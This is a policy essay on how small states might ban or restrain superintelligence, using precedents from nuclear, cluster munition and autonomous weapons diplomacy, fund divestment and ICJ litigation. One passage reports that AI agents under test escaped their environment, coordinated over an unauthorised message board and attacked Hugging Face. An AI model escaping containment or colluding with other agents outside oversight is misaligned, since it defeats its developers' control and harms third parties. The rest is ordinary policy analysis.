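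New Zealand's 1987 Act leaves private citizens free to work on nuclear weapons abroad, but a small country's ban on superintelligence could cover its citizens' work overseas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to apply their criminal laws against chemical weapons to their own nationals anywhere in the world.

A clause that banned citizens from working on superintelligence abroad would be hard to enforce. Most of the evidence would be on an American company's servers, and the United States would not normally extradite someone for work that is legal there. An engineer would risk arrest mainly by coming home. Some might resign, but others would stay away, and the country would lose touch with the citizens who know most about frontier AI. It might gain more by legally protecting those who report dangers to its government.

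The purchasing clause could cause the most trouble at home. Microsoft and Google sell email and office software as well as AI, so a ban on buying any of their products could force a ministry to replace that software because of research in another division. A ban on buying only their AI products would be easier to manage, but it would have little effect on the companies, since a country of five million has about 0.06 percent of the world's population.

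### Public investment

Norway has only about 5.6 million people, but its sovereign wealth fund is the largest in the world. The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, and technology shares made up about 23 percent of that, according to figures in NBIM's *The investments* (2026), a report by the fund's manager. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) gives its stakes in some of the leading AI and chip companies:

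| Company | Share owned by the fund | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | 1.17% | $50 billion |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion |
| TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker | 1.7% | $34 billion |
| SpaceX, which has an AI business | 0.05% | $1.22 billion |

These five holdings come to about 8 percent of the fund, or roughly $32,000 for every Norwegian.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global has long refused to invest in makers of certain weapons. The Norwegian government's *Observation and exclusion of companies* lists 14 companies excluded over nuclear weapons as of the end of 2025, including Airbus and Boeing, and two over cluster munitions. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) also name landmines, blinding lasers, tobacco and coal, but not AI. For weapons, the guidelines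 cover companies that make "key components". A similar rule for superintelligence could cover Nvidia and TSMC as well as the developers.

Norway has recently backed away from exclusions that might cost it this much. In August 2025 its oil fund excluded the American company Caterpillar because Israel was using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department disapproved, according to the pensions magazine IPE. The fund's ethics council was also investigating several technology companies over human rights and war. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the rules could force the fund to sell technology shares worth as much as $230 billion.

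That November, parliament suspended new exclusions. Stoltenberg argued that a fund without the world's biggest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund". For now the ethics council can only identify companies for the fund's managers to raise concerns with. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that this in effect protects sufficiently large companies from divestment.

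Norway may even reverse one of its Oil Fund's existing exclusions. In October 2026 a government committee proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons companies based in allied nuclear states, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026). Several parties objected, and the government will consult before deciding, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

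New Zealand gave up much less in 2008, when the NZ Super Fund, a public pension fund, announced its exclusions over cluster munitions and nuclear weapons testing. The excluded shares were then worth about $37 million, or 0.3 percent of its portfolio, while the technology shares that worried Stoltenberg were about 11 percent of Norway's fund. A government can easily exclude a small industry on principle, but excluding the leading AI companies would be harder because they are among the most valuable in the world.

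A ban might affect what a fund like the NZ Super Fund invests in, even without an investment clause. The fund considers public policy and international censure when deciding what to exclude, and it told the NZ Herald that it draws the boundary "consistently with legislation". It did not track its investments in delivery systems for nuclear weapons, and the 1987 Act's definition also leaves out missiles that can be separated from their warheads. If a superintelligence Act defined the offence only by its outcome, a fund that followed the Act closely might exclude no companies, because none has built a superintelligence.

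Excluding a company gives it a reason to change only if the fund will readmit it afterwards. New Zealand's fund readmitted four companies it had excluded over cluster munitions, according to BusinessDesk's *NZ Super Fund quits backing nuclear base operators, clears ex-cluster munitions makers*. But Norway's fund still listed Textron as a producer of cluster munitions at the end of 2025, nine years after the company said it would stop making them.

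#### Belgium's ban on financing cluster munitions

Belgium tried to influence foreign manufacturers by restricting their private financing. In March 2007 it became the first country to criminalize financing companies that produce cluster munitions, as JURIST (2007) reported. The law barred banks and others from lending to these companies, guaranteeing their debts or buying their shares on their own account. Violators faced up to five years in prison.

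Stop Explosive Investments' *Countries' best practices* (2018), a campaigners' review, found large gaps in the Belgian law. Funds that track an index were exempt. A bank could also finance a manufacturer's other projects if the company confirmed in writing that the money was not for the banned weapons. The law gave the government about a year to publish a list of companies, but more than ten years later it still had not. JURIST adds that two big Belgian banks, KBC and Fortis, had ended such investments before the law passed. If the imagined country copied the exemption for index funds, its own pension fund might be able to keep every AI share it owned.

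Other countries followed, and by April 2026 twelve members of the cluster munitions treaty had laws against such investment (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Graf (2022) reports in *Explosive Investments* that the investment that campaigners could find in the manufacturers fell from $43 billion in 2012 to $8.77 billion in 2018. Most of that drop came when Lockheed Martin, Textron and Orbital ATK stopped making the weapons and the campaigners took them off their list, so it does not mean that investors sold $34 billion of shares. Graf thinks financial and reputational pressure contributed to Textron's and Orbital ATK's decisions. By 2018 about 90 percent of the remaining investment came from China and South Korea, which are outside the treaty.

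Even that success may not last. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026).

A similar ban would put much less pressure on AI companies. Nvidia, for example, does not depend on the 1.28 percent of its shares that Norway's fund holds. If the fund sold its shares, it would also lose its votes. It voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, and it could use some of its votes to ask what a company is building and how the company tests it. Voting has limits too, since Alphabet's two founders control just over half of that company's votes.

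### Going to court

The diplomats working on clause 6 could also use the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Two Pacific countries have recently turned to it over global dangers, with very different results.

#### Vanuatu and the climate

In 2021 the government of Vanuatu, a country of about 330,000 people, took up a proposal by Pacific law students to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly requested an advisory opinion by consensus in March 2023, and the court gave it unanimously in July 2025. The court held that states have a duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies, and that a state in breach may owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, but it gives campaigners and national courts an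 authoritative statement of the law.

Any UN member could propose a similar question about AI. States already have a general duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries, so a government that let a company build an uncontrollable system might well be breaking that duty. But the court would be working from forecasts about superintelligence that experts dispute, whereas in the climate case it had treaties to interpret and scientific findings that governments had already accepted.

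The court's answer could also disappoint the country that asked. In 1996 the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A government racing a rival to superintelligence would probably say the same of its own survival. The answer could also take too long, since the climate opinion came 28 months after the request.

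A country could start this process without a domestic ban, but a ban would help a little because the court treats national laws as evidence of customary international law. A single law from a country with no AI developer would be very weak evidence, though forty such laws might carry some weight.

#### The Marshall Islands and nuclear weapons

The United States tested 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not agree to take part.

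In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the nuclear states had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that the country specifically opposed their conduct. The Marshall Islands had told the Nayarit conference that the nuclear states were failing in their obligations, but the court found this statement too general. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote.

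A superintelligence ban would probably also be too general to support a lawsuit against another government. A small state that wanted to sue would first have to write to a particular government, identify what it was doing wrong and give it a chance to reply. It would also need a legal obligation to rely on, and no AI treaty contains one like the disarmament obligation in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

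Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, which leaves Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, as the most plausible target. But since 2017 Britain has required six months' written notice of any case, and it can change its terms for accepting jurisdiction with immediate effect. It could therefore rule out cases about AI before a small state could file one.

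## What small states have done about advanced AI

No small state has yet banned superintelligence or sued another country over it. Small states have addressed advanced AI through conferences, UN resolutions and joint statements. Their longest campaign is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

### Autonomous weapons

In February 2023, Costa Rica invited governments from Latin America and the Caribbean to a conference in Belén. More than thirty of them endorsed a communiqué that called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Caribbean governments issued a similar declaration that September, and West African governments did so in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

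Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly. It sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025, and each passed easily in the Assembly's disarmament committee:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The resolutions committed governments to very little. The first asked the UN secretary-general to collect their views, and the second set up two days of informal talks in New York. Even so, the United States, which had voted for the first two, joined Russia in voting against the third.

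Austria also reused its method from the nuclear campaign. In April 2024 it held a conference in Vienna with officials from 144 states, along with the Red Cross, campaigners and technical experts. Alexander Kmentt, who had organised the 2014 conference on nuclear weapons, ran this one too.

The formal talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. A group of government experts has met there since 2017. It works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any result. The group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to finish a treaty by the end of that year, but they had not started negotiating one when the conference opened. Even if governments agreed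 there to start, they would have to write the treaty in 2027 or later.

By then 45 months had passed since Belén. Belgium's landmine law and the Austrian Pledge each led to a finished treaty in less than three years. Autonomous weapons should also be an easier subject than superintelligence, because armies already use weapons with considerable autonomy and diplomats can study what those weapons do.

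Costa Rica and Austria won over 150 votes without a domestic ban, so a small state evidently doesn't need one to win other countries' support. Belgium came closest to a domestic ban. In 2018 its parliament passed a resolution asking the government to keep autonomous weapons out of its army and to support an international ban. Belgium had been the first country to ban landmines and cluster munitions, and treaties followed both bans. No treaty followed the resolution, perhaps because a resolution is weaker than a law and Belgium had no autonomous weapons to give up.

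### The call from Finland and Norway

Frontier AI became an urgent subject for diplomats in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to an investigation described in Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

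In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of AI development. In response, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). However, Norway has no power to step in at a laboratory in San Francisco as it could at a Norwegian arms factory.

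Støre and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, published a joint appeal on 21 September, at the start of the General Assembly's busiest week (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

#### Who signed

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, partly because some counted people and others counted countries. The original list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The list therefore represents 20 countries, which is also the number given in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

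The list also grew:

| Date in 2026 | Countries, not counting the Commission | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 22 September | 21 | Stanciuc |
| 25 September | 26 | Perspektif |
| 2 November | About 30 | Teraz.sk |

The second figure comes from Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and the last from Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). France joined on 23 September. Two days later, Britain, Italy, Poland, the United States and China still had not joined.

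Half of the original twenty countries have fewer than 10 million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. The others include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. Small states therefore started a coalition without first passing a ban, and much larger countries joined within days.

The thirty countries that signed are less than half of the 65 that would make up a third of the UN's members, and they signed something much less demanding than a ban. If support shrinks as the commitment grows, as it did with nuclear weapons, far fewer would sign a treaty against superintelligence.

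#### What they asked for

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

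None of this would prohibit anyone from building an AI system. The call begins with the benefits of AI and does not mention superintelligence. It also addresses its demand for mandatory testing to companies, which is odd because a test is mandatory only if someone can compel a company to run it. Testing before release would not help much if a system were dangerous while its developer was training it or using it internally. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during OpenAI's own tests.

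The proposal for capability thresholds comes closest to a ban. An institution responsible for detecting when a model crosses a threshold would need a definition of that threshold and a way to measure it, as would a superintelligence treaty. But the leaders propose a meeting only after a model crosses the threshold, so they would have to set it well below the level of capability that is dangerous.

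Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* for the broadcaster NRK, reported that two Norwegian professors thought Støre's AI appeal would achieve little. Morten Goodwin, who works on AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. He said such appeals could have some effect in the long run, but that the race was happening now. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, said the appeal contains no treaty, obligation or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. Støre himself accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

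A domestic ban would answer Langford's complaint, since a law does create obligations, but not Goodwin's.

The call is also some evidence that a frightening incident can speed governments up. It came exactly two months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, which is very fast for diplomacy, although the text requires nothing of the governments that agreed to it.

### How the United States and China replied

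President Trump addressed the General Assembly the day after Støre and Stubb published their appeal. He rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But he also said the United States would watch AI closely and try to lead safely and responsibly.

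On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China's position as the opposite. China has promoted international AI institutions for some time, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

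That makes China more receptive to small states, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a ban. China would gain influence over the rules from an organisation based in Shanghai, whereas a ban would restrict its companies. China also didn't sign the September call for testing, shared standards and a discussion of a new institution, all of which fall short of a ban.

The two governments have moved apart since November 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain and so accepted that managing the risks of advanced models required international cooperation. Three years later the risks were much clearer, yet neither government would sign a similarly mild text from Finland and Norway.

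The two countries have, however, made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. This is moderately good news for anyone worried about superintelligence, because it shows that they can agree on something. It is less encouraging for a small state that hopes to lead, because they stayed out of the agreement that small states had organised.

Small states did at least help put AI on the international agenda. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's UN general debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. El Salvador and Estonia had chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states.

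### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris to sign another text. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Finland, Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

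The companies promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Britain and Japan, which had not signed the September call at its launch, signed this one, but the United States, China and Google did not.

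Such a text appeals to a small state mainly because the developers take part. But their participation also means that nobody can use the text to argue against building superintelligence. Its first sentence affirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", and OpenAI would probably not have signed a text that made its own plans a crime.

### Why New Zealand has not led

Judging by its history, New Zealand may be the country most likely to ban superintelligence first. But unlike Australia, it did not help launch the September call.

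New Zealand's centre-right government under Christopher Luxon chose a "light touch" approach to AI, relying on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, instead of passing a general AI Act. This fits its strategy of using foreign AI to raise productivity. It is awkward for a country to encourage its businesses to adopt AI while warning the world that the technology may be uncontrollable.

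In June 2026 New Zealand's cyber security agency joined its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) in urging organisations to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness*. New Zealand was dealing with AI through the same ties with American intelligence that it had put at risk in 1985 over nuclear ships.

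#### What the local experts want

New Zealand's experts disagree about how much the country should try to do abroad. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) collected some of their views in mid-September, after the heads of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow development.

Alexander Gillespie, a professor of international law at the University of Waikato, comes closest to the reasoning behind a ban. In *Prioritise the greatest risks*, an article on where New Zealand should stand, Gillespie (2026) argues for precaution, with a pause as the default when the danger is serious. Developers would then have to show that it was safe to continue, instead of critics having to show that it was not.

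Others would start with domestic policy. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reported that researchers in computing and law, including the AI lecturer Andrew Lensen, doubted that countries could agree on a global pact to restrain AI. They wanted clearer regulation and a national AI office, which would also give New Zealand a stronger voice in international talks. They were worried about harms people already suffer, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Tom Barraclough, who works on law and technology at the Brainbox Institute, also puts domestic capacity first.

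These positions can be combined, because a government that wanted to pause dangerous development would need people who could tell which development was dangerous, and an AI office could employ them. The same staff could write a better definition of superintelligence than the one in the British draft. But an office would take time to set up, and if Gillespie is right about the risk, there is a case for passing a simple law now and improving it later.

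#### Why the nuclear precedent has not carried over

A mass movement supported New Zealand's 1987 nuclear-free Act. No AI campaign in the country has come near that size, so a party would gain few votes by proposing a ban and lose few by ignoring the subject.

New Zealanders also had French bomb tests and American warships nearby to oppose. They encounter frontier AI as a useful program on an office computer, while the dangerous part of the work happens overseas, out of sight. Lensen's colleagues mention the harms that people in New Zealand can see, and a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about those.

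American trade pressure is another reason for caution, but it doesn't fully explain that caution, because Canada and Australia also depend on the United States and still signed the September call.

New Zealand's other attempts at leadership suggest that a local event matters a great deal. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack online. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to remove terrorist content from the internet. The United States did not join until 2021, under a new president. New Zealand could bring the companies together because the attack had happened there, which made it hard to accuse the country of seeking attention.

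In November 2021, New Zealand's Labour government announced that it would work for an international ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for others. The policy built on the country's disarmament tradition and on diplomats who already knew the subject. Superintelligence, however, is so far mainly a commercial project, so it falls to the ministry responsible for business and innovation, whose job is to encourage technology.

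Before the general election of November 2026, Labour's technology spokesman, Reuben Davidson, said that Luxon's AI strategy did not give New Zealanders the security they deserve (Otago Daily Times, *Current AI strategy doesn’t give Kiwis the security they deserve*). Outlawing superintelligence would go much further than giving people more protection from AI. A change of government would make New Zealand more likely to sign joint statements and set up an AI office, but probably only slightly more likely to pass a ban.

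### Which country might go first

Norway is the most active small state on frontier AI. It will lead digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, and Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier model safety will be its main priority. However, Støre has said that AI should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of it, so he wants development to continue. Three days after the Paris meeting, his government agreed to work more closely with Britain on AI security, computing power and defence, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway also owns many shares in AI companies.

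Austria has the best record of turning a humanitarian worry into a treaty, but its EU membership is a legal obstacle to a ban. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The Act doesn't cover military and national security uses, so Austria could try to justify a ban on security grounds, but a company could challenge it in court. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Latvia, which all signed the September call, would face the same obstacle. Norway and Iceland might too, because they adopt most of the EU's single-market rules.

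Costa Rica is freer to act and looks like a better candidate. It has no army, and its diplomats already know how to build this kind of coalition because the country hosted the Belén conference and presided over the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. But the United States buys nearly half of Costa Rica's exported goods, and in 2025 it revoked the visas of several Costa Rican legislators who had opposed shutting Chinese companies out of the country's 5G network. Legislators would have good reason to expect trouble over an AI law that the US government opposed.

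Sierra Leone gets less attention, though it hosted the West African conference on autonomous weapons and signed the Paris declaration. A ban there would cost little and be legally simple. But other governments could easily overlook it, because Sierra Leone is poor, has few diplomats to promote a treaty, and is not usually copied by other countries.

Any of these governments could pass a narrow ban within months, and campaigners such as ControlAI could give it a draft. The governments with the most experience of this kind of diplomacy have so far chosen conferences and joint statements instead. A country that had passed a ban could present it to all 193 UN members at the next UN dialogue on AI, in New York in May 2027.
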